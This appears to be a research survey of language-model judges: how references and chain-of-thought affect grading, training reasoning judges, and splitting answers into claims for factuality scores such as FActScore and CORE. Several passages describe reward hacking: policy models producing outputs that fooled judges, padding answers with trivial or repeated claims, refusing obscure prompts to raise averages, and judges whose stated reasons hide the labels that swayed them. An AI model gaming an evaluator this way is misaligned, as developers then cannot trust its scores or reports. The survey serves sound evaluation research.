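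GPT-5 still rejected only 1.3% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, but it accepted 7.4% of the original answers, which were true. Accepting a true answer counts as an error in this experiment, but it would be the right grade in a benchmark with careless references, like the one with the impossible triangle. Making judges follow the reference more closely therefore improves grading only if the references are more reliable than the judge's own knowledge.

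### Tasks with many good answers

A request for a travel blog post or a summary has no single right answer, so a good candidate may look nothing like the reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reference still helps the judge. Eleven open models compared pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote most of the references.

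The main prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as an effective and factually correct example. It tells the judge to check the facts in both candidates against the reference, work out why the reference is a good response, and then compare how closely each candidate matches it. It also discourages content that goes beyond the reference. The judge still has to decide which candidate follows the instruction better, so the reference serves as a guide. A second prompt, RefMatch, only has the judge pick the candidate more similar to the reference.

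| Prompt | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Basic comparison, no reference | 72.3% |
| The researchers' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Older prompt with the same kind of reference | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% |
| RefEval | 79.1% |

The researchers' prompt with a reference answer improved on the basic prompt by 6.8 points. It improved on their own prompt without a reference, which is the fairer comparison, by 5.4 points. Adding a reference with little explanation of how to use it brought only a small improvement. References also made the judges agree with each other more often, in 81.4% of cases instead of 76.6%.

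Some of this gain comes from giving weaker judges references written by a stronger model, GPT-4o. A developer who can afford a GPT-4o reference for every question could instead have GPT-4o judge the answers directly, but using references is cheaper when many models answer the same questions, because each reference can be reused for every model. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o itself also judged better when given high-quality references written by people.

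They then used the method to train two small models on their own verdicts. The models scored an average of 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard when they judged with references than when they judged without them. Both benchmarks also use language models as judges, so these gains are weaker evidence than agreement with people.

References can also make grading worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Judges given a correct reference summary did no better than judges that saw only the summary under review (balanced accuracy of 0.552 and 0.565, respectively). Giving judges the original article improved their precision, the share of reported errors that were real, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. References did help on questions with a single answer.

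The results may conflict because the two studies gave the judge different tasks. In the study by Shi and colleagues, references raised the judge's score for choosing between two summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%. A judge can use the reference as a rough example of a good summary when making that choice, but when looking for errors, it may treat every true statement missing from the reference as a mistake.

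A legal exam case has a model solution, but a student can argue for a different one. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from exams in German public law, the judges align each essay with the reference solution section by section. They compare the results, legal reasoning and citations, and give credit for a deviation only if it is legally sound. Deciding whether a deviation is sound requires legal knowledge, so the judge has to solve part of the problem itself.

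The benchmark also submits three control answers for every case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. The second control is particularly useful because it is competent legal writing that answers another question. If it gets a decent grade, the judge is probably rewarding the style of a good exam and giving too little weight to the content.

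## Asking the judge to reason before it scores

When grading an answer requires solving part of the problem, chain-of-thought scoring lets the judge do that before it gives a score. In the 2023 maths test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 failed less than half as often when it solved each problem first. Larger, later studies found that the benefit depends on the judge, the task and how the program reads the score.

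### Four practices that share a name

Papers use "chain-of-thought" and "explanation" for four different practices:

| Practice | What happens | Can the text change the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the score | The judge analyses the answer, then scores it | Yes |
| Explanation after the score | The judge scores the answer, then gives reasons | No |
| Fixed evaluation steps | A model writes general grading steps once, and every prompt includes them | Yes, but the steps are the same for every answer |
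| Built-in reasoning | Training has taught the model to reason at length before it replies | Yes |

The order matters because each token a model writes depends only on the text before it. Suppose a judge grades the answer that dates *Frankenstein* to 1816, using a rubric that gives a 5 for no errors and a 3 if the author is right but a detail is wrong. A judge that scores first might write "5. The answer names the right author, although the book appeared in 1818." The correction can't affect the score, because the judge has already written it. A judge that reasons first might write "The author is right, but the book appeared in 1818, so the date is wrong. Score: 3."

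The output format determines whether the judge reasons before it scores, even when the instructions suggest a different order. A prompt printed in *BoRP* (2026) tells the judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but allows only a single line of output, which starts with the score. The paper labels this prompt "Score-then-Reason".

*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) measured how scores change when the judge writes its reasons before or after the score. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now outdated, rated 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 gave an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. A newer version's average hardly changed (7.54 and 7.69). The study has no human labels, so it can't show which order is more accurate. *Leveraging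 LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that analysing first did better on 85% of its evaluation metrics. When the judge rated first, its scores didn't always match the reasons that followed.

### G-Eval's fixed steps

The "chain-of-thought" in G-Eval is a numbered list of evaluation steps and contains no reasoning about the answer being graded. A model writes the list after being given the task, the criteria, and the words "Evaluation steps:". Every grading prompt then includes this list, and the judge returns only a number.

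Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested these steps with an early ChatGPT model as the judge. On news summaries, the steps raised the correlation with human ratings for coherence, consistency and relevance but lowered it for fluency. On dialogue, they made no significant difference to the correlation for three criteria and lowered it for the fourth. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

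They also varied what the judge had to write. The table shows the correlation with human ratings, averaged over four criteria:

| Prompt | News summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, score only | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| No steps, score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| No steps, score and then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| No steps, analysis and then score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

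Asking the judge to explain its score afterwards can still change the score, because the instruction is already in the prompt when the judge writes it. Chiang and Lee suggest that the instruction steers the model towards scores that are easier to justify. With the free-answer prompt, the judge still mostly wrote a single number, yet on dialogue the correlation rose just as much, so a good part of the gain may have a simpler cause: the prompt no longer demands only a score. Analysing first raised the correlation by another 0.03 to 0.07 over explaining afterwards, which Chiang and Lee didn't consider enough to recommend one over the other.

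### Models with built-in reasoning

Some recent models can switch their built-in reasoning on and off, which allows a cleaner comparison. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each judge picked the better of two answers from RewardBench, in both orders. The researchers also tried other ways to improve the judge with its reasoning switched off. These are the results for the largest of the three models, with accuracy in percent and compute relative to the plain judge:

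| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Three runs combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven graded examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
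| Built-in reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning added 10.5 points for 1.8 times the compute. The paper compares this with the seven examples, the alternative that used the most compute, which added 4.5 points for 8.2 times the compute. A rubric added slightly more points than the examples with about a sixth of their compute. The reference added 6.2 points, although its compute figure presumably leaves out the work of writing the references. Reasoning still does best on average, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with the examples suggests.

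On safety, judges scored 7.6 points higher with a rubric than with reasoning. Whether a refusal is right depends on a policy, and a judge can't reason its way to a policy it hasn't seen. The main results leave out the obvious combination, a judge with both reasoning and a rubric. Very small judges gained little from reasoning on the harder tasks. Even with it, the 0.6-billion-parameter model got 46.6% on hard chat and 48.1% on safety, slightly worse than guessing.

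The researchers also tested how easily they could sway the 4-billion-parameter model. They swapped the order of the answers, padded the worse one, or inserted sentences such as "90% of people prefer this answer." Across six kinds of interference, the judge kept its verdict in 91% of cases with reasoning and 85% without. Reasoning helped most against padding, raising the rate from 73.9% to 83.5%. Some verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun without interference, because the judges sampled their replies at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7. The direction of the result fits the tests with swapped references, where models with built-in reasoning followed the reference far more reliably than most others.

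### Training a judge to reason

Developers can also train a model to reason as a judge. With reinforcement learning, they need pairs of answers with a known winner, but they don't need human-written examples of good reasoning.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 such pairs without human labels. For 5,000 maths problems, the losing answer reached a wrong result. For 17,000 requests from real chats, a model distorted the request and then answered the distorted version, so the losing answer is fluent but answers the wrong question.

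During training, the judge grades the same pair several times, each time writing its reasoning and a verdict. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the whole text of the correct attempts, including the reasoning, more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that pair. *JURIST* (2026) trains small judges of computer code in a similar way, with a reward that depends only on picking the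 right solution.

J1 also tests a stricter reward to reduce position bias, in which the judge is rewarded only if it picks the better answer in both orders. On pairs with objectively correct answers, this cut the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped from 36.8% to 28.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A third version scores each answer separately and is rewarded if the better answer gets the higher score. This pointwise judge can't have position bias, but it gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of pairs. It ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly, while the pairwise judge with the stricter reward got 43.9% right in both orders.

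Training with J1 raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on JudgeBench from 48.6% to 60.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 32.3% to 42.0%. The trained judges typically wrote a few hundred tokens in which they listed criteria, worked out their own reference answer and rechecked the candidate answers.

These gains mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of practice on thousands of judging examples. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) could separate the two in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* because they trained judges both with and without reasoning. Their Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce scores from 0 to 9 given by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Before this training, the judges generally agreed better with the larger model when they reasoned. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, so on a fixed test, practice can replace much of what reasoning contributes.

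The reasoning judges in that study first imitated the larger model's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

Here $s$ is the larger model's score and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's. If the larger model gives a 7, a judge's score of 5 still earns 0.95 and a 0 earns 0.40, while an invalid score earns −1. Near misses lose so little that it isn't surprising this stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format. The share of malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to below 1%.

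The fixed test didn't show a difference that appeared when the judges graded another model during its training. Only the models trained with reasoning judges later got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But those scores came from outputs that fooled the judges, so they aren't evidence of better answers.

### When reasoning narrows the scores

Reasoning first can make a judge less accurate when its score is probability-weighted, meaning the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges from 2024 with and without an instruction to explain briefly before judging. When the judges gave scores, the weighted score was more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

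The cause seems to be that the judge commits itself while it reasons. The table takes the two answers with weighted scores of 4.1 and 3.7 from the earlier example and adds invented figures for the same judge after reasoning. Answer A is slightly better than B:

| | Probability of 3 | Of 4 | Of 5 | Weighted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no reasoning | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.10 | 0.70 |
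| B, no reasoning | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.70 | 0.64 |
| A, after reasoning | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 0.14 |
| B, after reasoning | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3.99 | 0.17 |

Without reasoning, the judge assigns different probabilities to the possible scores for each answer, and the weighted scores differ by 0.40. When it reasons first, it writes "a good answer with small gaps" about both, which makes a score of 4 almost certain for each. The weighted scores then differ by only 0.01, and a slight change in wording could reverse their order.

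The doubts haven't necessarily disappeared. Over all the reasoning texts $t$ that the judge might write, the probability of a score $s$ is

$$p(s) = \sum_t p(t)\, p(s \mid t)$$

A single run shows only one of the terms $p(s \mid t)$. If the judge reasoned about A many times, some runs might end in a 3 and others in a 5, and their average could recover some of the lost detail. Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't test this, but Whitehouse and colleagues averaged several runs of J1's pointwise judge and found that accuracy rose and ties became rarer.

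In the real data, reasoning cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039 of the width of the scale. On the nine-point scale used, that is a drop from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The effect on accuracy depended on the judge and on the method:

| Accuracy on RewardBench, weighted by probability | Separate scores: no reasoning | With reasoning | Direct comparison: no reasoning | With reasoning |
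|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.4% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 63.8% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

When the judges scored each answer separately, reasoning first made the three small judges 6.6 to 10.6 points worse, but GPT-4o only 0.6 points worse. When the program used only the most probable score, reasoning made the four judges an average of 1.4 points worse, though GPT-4o did slightly better with it. When the judges compared answers directly, the small ones needed the reasoning, and Prometheus did no better than guessing without it.

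This makes the conflict with Jayarao and colleagues smaller than it looks, because their small judges also made direct comparisons, but some conflict remains. On RewardBench's maths and coding questions, where working through the problem should help most, the brief explanation lowered Llama's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored answers separately. Perhaps a short explanation leads a small model to settle on a verdict but is too short for it to find the error. Each setting used only one reasoning prompt, so a better prompt might also have changed the result.

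### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can get the reward even when its reasons are poor. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, had each judge list its five main reasons, and used another model to match the two lists one to one.

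In one example, models had to choose between two sets of advertisements that were meant to stay under 100 characters and promote something called "Tips". OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the right set. O3 pointed out that the other set broke the limit and left out the name, and it matched three of the four points an expert had listed. O3-mini praised the winner's emojis and its heading, which said there were fewer than 100 characters, and matched none of the expert's points. Across 19 models, even the best matched only about 40% of the experts' points. But a second expert might list different points, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

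Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of experts' points that the judge's reasons matched fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, which is higher when matching reasons come early in the list. If an expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the reward for the reasons is $(1/1 + 2/3)/4$, or 0.42. A wrong verdict makes the total reward zero. With this reward, the share of matched points rose to 37%, and Qwen3-30B scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone.

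A judge can give the same reasons as an expert and still have decided on other grounds. To find out what moves a verdict, researchers change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict follows. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with six judges and 100 pairs of texts from each of two datasets, one of factual explanations and one of creative writing. They added an invented label to each text, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped the labels. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge picks the first text under the two labellings. The researchers also counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label. The results for creative writing were:

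| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Mentions the date | Shift towards "educated" author | Mentions education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its verdicts shifted by only three points. Whether an explanation mentions a label doesn't prove whether the label affected the verdict. Some of the other shifts may be reasonable for factual questions, because an answer from 2025 is more likely to be up to date than one from 1950, but that reasoning hardly applies to stories.

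The study describes its results as a failure of chain-of-thought, but its prompt asks for the selected response first and the reason second, so it tests explanations written after the verdict. These explanations left out a cause that demonstrably changed the verdict, which makes them a poor tool for detecting bias. The study doesn't show whether the same judges would have followed the labels if they had reasoned first.

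Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to reduce this kind of influence. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries that one model had written as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older type of program. The judges worked in three ways: they gave a direct verdict, they received a list of criteria, or they first wrote notes with quotations and then had to score from those notes without changing them. In a separate test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The ranges cover the five judges:

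| | Direct verdict | With criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the summaries a tie when there are no labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changes its verdict when false labels are corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary, in percentage points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |

Writing the evidence first made the judges far more stable. Part of that stability may come from their frequent ties, which are right for these summaries but would be wrong if one summary were better. The study doesn't show that writing the evidence first helps judges pick the better of two unequal summaries more often, and it reports no confidence intervals.

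Adding criteria made the judges more vulnerable to padding and to a confident tone. The paper describes this method as structured reasoning before the decision, but the printed prompt again asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the result is weak evidence against reasoning first. It is better evidence that naming criteria such as completeness can give a judge a seemingly legitimate reason to prefer the longer answer.

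The paper also reports that when the verdict stayed the same under different labels, the explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical. These figures are hard to interpret because unrelated texts would score about 0.5 under the paper's formula, and two explanations of the same verdict should score well below that. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

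### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning helps most when a judge compares two answers and can find the decisive difference by working through them. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge got 16.6% of the pairs right only with reasoning and 1.7% right only without it. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so reasoning fixed only slightly more errors than it introduced. Jayarao and colleagues suggest using the faster mode without reasoning for easy cases and reasoning for the rest. That requires a way to recognise hard cases, and one sign would be a verdict that changes when the order of the answers is swapped.

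For scoring answers separately on matters of taste, a small judge that doesn't reason and uses probability-weighted scores is cheaper and may well be more accurate, although the evidence comes from 2024 models. For rules that a developer has set, such as when a model should refuse, a good rubric matters more than reasoning. Reasoning can't replace a reference answer when the question is too hard for the judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that references written by the judge didn't help on questions it had answered wrongly.

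Judges that reason at length need a token limit high enough for them to reach a verdict. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a limit of 4,096 tokens lowered a judge's JudgeBench score from 88.3 to 83.7 because some responses ended before the verdict. A program that drops unfinished responses without reporting them would hide this loss. It would probably also remove many of the hardest questions from the test, since these tend to need the longest reasoning.

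## Splitting an answer into claims

However well a judge reasons, a single score for a long answer doesn't show which parts are wrong. Here is an answer to a question about *Frankenstein* with one error, because the novel appeared in 1818:

> Everyone should read Frankenstein. Mary Shelley published this brilliant novel anonymously in London in 1816, and some early readers thought that Percy Shelley had written it. A film followed in 1931. The scientist is called Henry and has an assistant named Fritz.

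A judge might give this answer a 7 out of 10 and give the same score to one with the right date and a wrong name for the assistant, so the score doesn't show which detail is wrong. Grading each sentence separately is still too coarse, because the second sentence mixes a wrong date with several true statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such mixtures in 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in biographies. It therefore splits each answer into claims and calculates the percentage that a source supports. In one of its examples, two biographies scored 66.7% and 10.0%, while a rule requiring every claim to be supported would give both a zero.

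### The FActScore formula

FActScore's models are long out of date, but many later methods build on its design. A program first splits the answer into sentences. A language model splits each sentence into claims with one piece of information each, and a second model decides whether the source supports each claim. The score for an answer $y$ is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

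Here $A_y$ is the list of claims, $C$ is the source, and the term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. The score for a model $M$ is the average over the prompts $x$ that it answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\big]$$

If a model answers three prompts with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and declines a fourth, its FActScore is 0.6. The average leaves out declined prompts, so a model can raise its score by refusing to write about obscure people.

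A model could also score well by writing only one safe sentence. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* page, the released software therefore lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 claims, which is about two sentences. Users can change this threshold or turn the penalty off. The formula in the paper has no such penalty, so two "FActScores" reported for very short answers may have been calculated differently.

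In the original test, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and human annotators corrected the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The researchers had expected PerplexityAI to score higher because it could have copied Wikipedia. But about 16% of its claims were irrelevant to the person, often because it had copied unrelated search results. The annotators set these claims aside without checking them, yet the published scores are consistent only if they were counted as unsupported. Without them, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85%, so counting them lowered its score more than the claims that failed the check did.

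### From a paragraph to a list of claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a three-stage method for extracting claims. The stages would work roughly like this on the *Frankenstein* answer.

In the selection stage, a model reads each sentence with the question and the surrounding text, and decides whether it contains anything that can be checked. The model drops "Everyone should read Frankenstein" because it is a recommendation. It keeps the second sentence but removes the opinion "brilliant".

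The disambiguation stage replaces pronouns and fills in missing context. "It" becomes *Frankenstein*, and "a film" becomes a film of *Frankenstein*. "The scientist" could be the character in the book or in the film, but most readers would choose the film, because the previous sentence is about the film. If readers probably wouldn't agree on a meaning, Claimify leaves out the whole sentence, even if other parts are clear.

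The last stage splits the remaining sentences:

1. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein*.
2. *Frankenstein* was first published anonymously.
3. *Frankenstein* was first published in London.
4. *Frankenstein* was first published in 1816.
5. Some early readers thought that Percy Shelley had written *Frankenstein*.
6. A film of *Frankenstein* appeared in 1931.
7. The scientist [in the 1931 film of *Frankenstein*] is called Henry.
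8. The scientist [in the 1931 film of *Frankenstein*] has an assistant named Fritz.

The brackets mark context that the extractor has inferred, which is less reliable than what the sentence itself contains.

Simpler extractors do all of this in one request. A prompt printed in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tells the model to extract every checkable claim, split compound sentences and add nothing new. It also tells the model to prefer recall over precision, which means listing a doubtful claim rather than missing a real one.

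Each of these steps can go wrong, and the checker will then grade something other than the answer:

| Error | What the extractor returns | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted claim | Nothing about the date | The only error disappears, and the answer scores 7 out of 7 |
| Invented claim | "The 1931 film was made in London" | The answer loses points for something it doesn't contain |
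| Lost qualifier | "Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" | A true statement about early readers becomes a false one about the author |
| Changed meaning | "The scientist in *Frankenstein* is called Henry" | The claim fails against a source on the novel, where he is called Victor |

The last error is hard to spot because the claim looks complete. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, who argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" doesn't mention electric vehicles, so a search might find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would then mark a correct sentence as wrong.

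### How finely to cut

With the eight claims above, the answer scores 7/8, or 0.875. Another extractor might keep related details together and return only four claims:

1. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* anonymously in London in 1816.
2. Some early readers thought that Percy Shelley had written *Frankenstein*.
3. A film of *Frankenstein* appeared in 1931.
4. In the 1931 film, the scientist is called Henry and has an assistant named Fritz.

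The same answer with the same error now scores 3/4, or 0.75. But splitting an answer into more claims doesn't always raise its score. If the extractor attached the wrong date to all four claims about the publication, four of the eight claims would be false and the score would be 0.5.

Splitting an answer into claims has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits naturally into one claim per state. Each of those claims could be split further, into claims as basic as "California exists".

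Extractors differ widely in how many claims they find. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models extracted claims from news articles. GPT-4o found an average of 22.4 per article, with a range from 9 to 72, while Gemma-27b averaged 14.0. If one claim in each list were false, an article with the average number of claims would score about 95.5% with GPT-4o's list and 92.9% with Gemma-27b's. Models and people can be much closer on single sentences. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims.

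*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) shows how much scores can change with the pipeline. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% in the two original versions of FActScore, and 50.1% in a new version built on open models. The first two versions use the same extractor, so the 13-point difference between them comes from the checker alone. The third changes both the extractor and the checker, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Across ten models, the new scores still correlated with each set of old ones at over 0.99, and only GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the top two, swapped ranks. Scores from different pipelines therefore can't be compared, but a single pipeline can still rank models of clearly different quality.

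### Trivial and repeated claims

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so "Mary Shelley was a person" counts as much as the year of publication. A model can therefore raise its score by adding trivial claims, without correcting its errors. If the *Frankenstein* answer included eight more statements such as "Frankenstein is a book", its score would rise from 0.875 to 15/16, or 0.94.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two small models to exploit this weakness. One version of each learned to write trivial statements about a person, and another learned to repeat easy facts in different words. They then scored the biographies with and without their own filter, which is also called CORE:

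| Biographies written by | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, beat the normal Mistral by 28 points just by writing trivial statements. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact before it can repeat it.

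CORE sits between the extractor and the checker and decides which claims count. It gives each claim $i$ a weight $w_i$ and sets $x_i$ to 1 if it keeps the claim and 0 if not. It then solves this problem:

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if claim } i \text{ implies claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

The condition removes redundant claims. For example, "A film of *Frankenstein* appeared in 1931" implies "There is a film of *Frankenstein*", so CORE can keep only one of them. Another condition guards against invented claims by limiting how many of the kept claims do not follow from the text they came from.

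The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial things about the subject, such as "Mary Shelley was a person" or "Mary Shelley is famous". If $H$ is the set of these trivial statements, the weight of claim $c$ is

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \big(-\log p(c \mid h)\big)$$

A small model estimates the probability $p$. If it gives "Mary Shelley was a human being" a probability of 0.99, the claim's weight is 0.01, and if it gives "Mary Shelley published a novel anonymously" a probability of 0.05, the weight is 3.0. In the experiments, CORE also removed any claim that followed directly from a trivial statement.

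The weights also prevent a model from getting credit by listing every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed on both heads and tails, one of the two separate claims is true. But the combined claim is much more surprising than the two separate claims put together, so CORE checks it as a single claim and marks it false.

The experiment shows that CORE resists these tricks, but the researchers didn't compare its scores with human labels, so it doesn't show that they are closer to human judgment. The filter also changes the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, the normal Mistral's score fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, and it isn't clear which figure is more accurate. CORE is most useful when developers train a model to raise its factuality score, since the model can then learn to pad its answers.

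### Comparing extractors

Much of a typical chatbot answer can't be true or false, but FActScore's extractor, which was designed for biographies, turns everything into claims. SAFE, a 2024 method that checks claims with Google Search, uses nearly the same extraction prompt. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) lists some of the results, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to "Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic Museums in the world".

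VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each must describe a single event or state, with all the details needed to identify it, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" counts as one claim. The extractor processes one sentence at a time, with up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence as context for resolving pronouns. It extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies, 0.92 from answers to ordinary chatbot requests and 0.03 from short stories. FActScore found 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, though these were different texts.

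Three people compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The setup somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the judges were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and SAFE ran without its step for removing irrelevant claims. The result also gives little information about what VeriScore leaves out.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured that by running four extractors, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The fourth, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. To measure coverage, they split each sentence into its details, labeled each detail as verifiable or not, and checked which ones appeared in the extracted claims.

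| | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 12,406 | 7,420 | 22,786 | 27,717 |
| Claims that follow from the answer | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| Verifiable details covered | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Unverifiable details left out | 88.8% | 96.9% | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Good results in the context test | 80.6% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims contain little unverifiable material, but it misses 44% of the details that could be checked, so a grader using it won't catch errors in those details. SAFE and DnD miss far less but include most of the unverifiable material, and about one in nine of DnD's claims doesn't follow from the answer. Claimify best balances including checkable details with leaving out unverifiable ones, at least on this dataset.

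The context test is meant to detect claims whose meaning changes when they stand alone. A model adds as much context as possible to each claim, and a checker searches for evidence and gives a verdict on both the original and the expanded version. A claim fails if the two verdicts differ, or if both versions pass but the evidence for the original doesn't support the expanded version. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" might pass because of a building architect called John Miller, even though the answer was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. Claimify has a small lead on this test, and it had no significant advantage over VeriScore when the checker used Bing instead of Google. For all four methods, adding context changed the verdict on roughly 12% to 13% of claims. Some of these changes may come from the separate searches, which can return different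 pages for similar claims.

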